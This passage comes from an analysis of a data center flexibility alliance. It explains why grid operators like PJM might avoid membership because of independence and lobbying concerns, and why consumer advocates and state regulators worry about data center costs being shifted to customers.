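The regional operators have the clearest reason to stay out. PJM must be independent of the companies that trade in its market, and Constellation, NRG, AES and RWE all sell power. Harder reports that the alliance plans to lobby the operators. If PJM were a member, it would be helping to lobby itself, and a power plant owner who lost money under the resulting rules could question whether PJM had treated everyone fairly.

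Taking part in research is less of a problem for grid operators. PJM joined the Aurora project, and at least five of the seven US regional operators have taken part in DCFlex or Flex MOSAIC: PJM, ERCOT, and the operators in California, the Midwest and the Great Plains. Operators could also attend the alliance's meetings without becoming members, which would make Parker's word "convenes" accurate.

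#### Consumer groups

A consumer advocate might want data center developers to pay for every upgrade they cause. That would be hard to reconcile with the alliance's fourth principle, which lets a flexible data center claim credit for the benefits it brings. State regulators have a similar concern. When EPRI launched Flex MOSAIC, Ann Rendahl, president of the state regulators' national association, said it should help regulators assess data centers without shifting costs to customers.

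The alliance may not have looked for members of this kind. Parker's description of who takes part ranges from AI platforms to utilities and grid operators but doesn't include households or the organizations that represent them.
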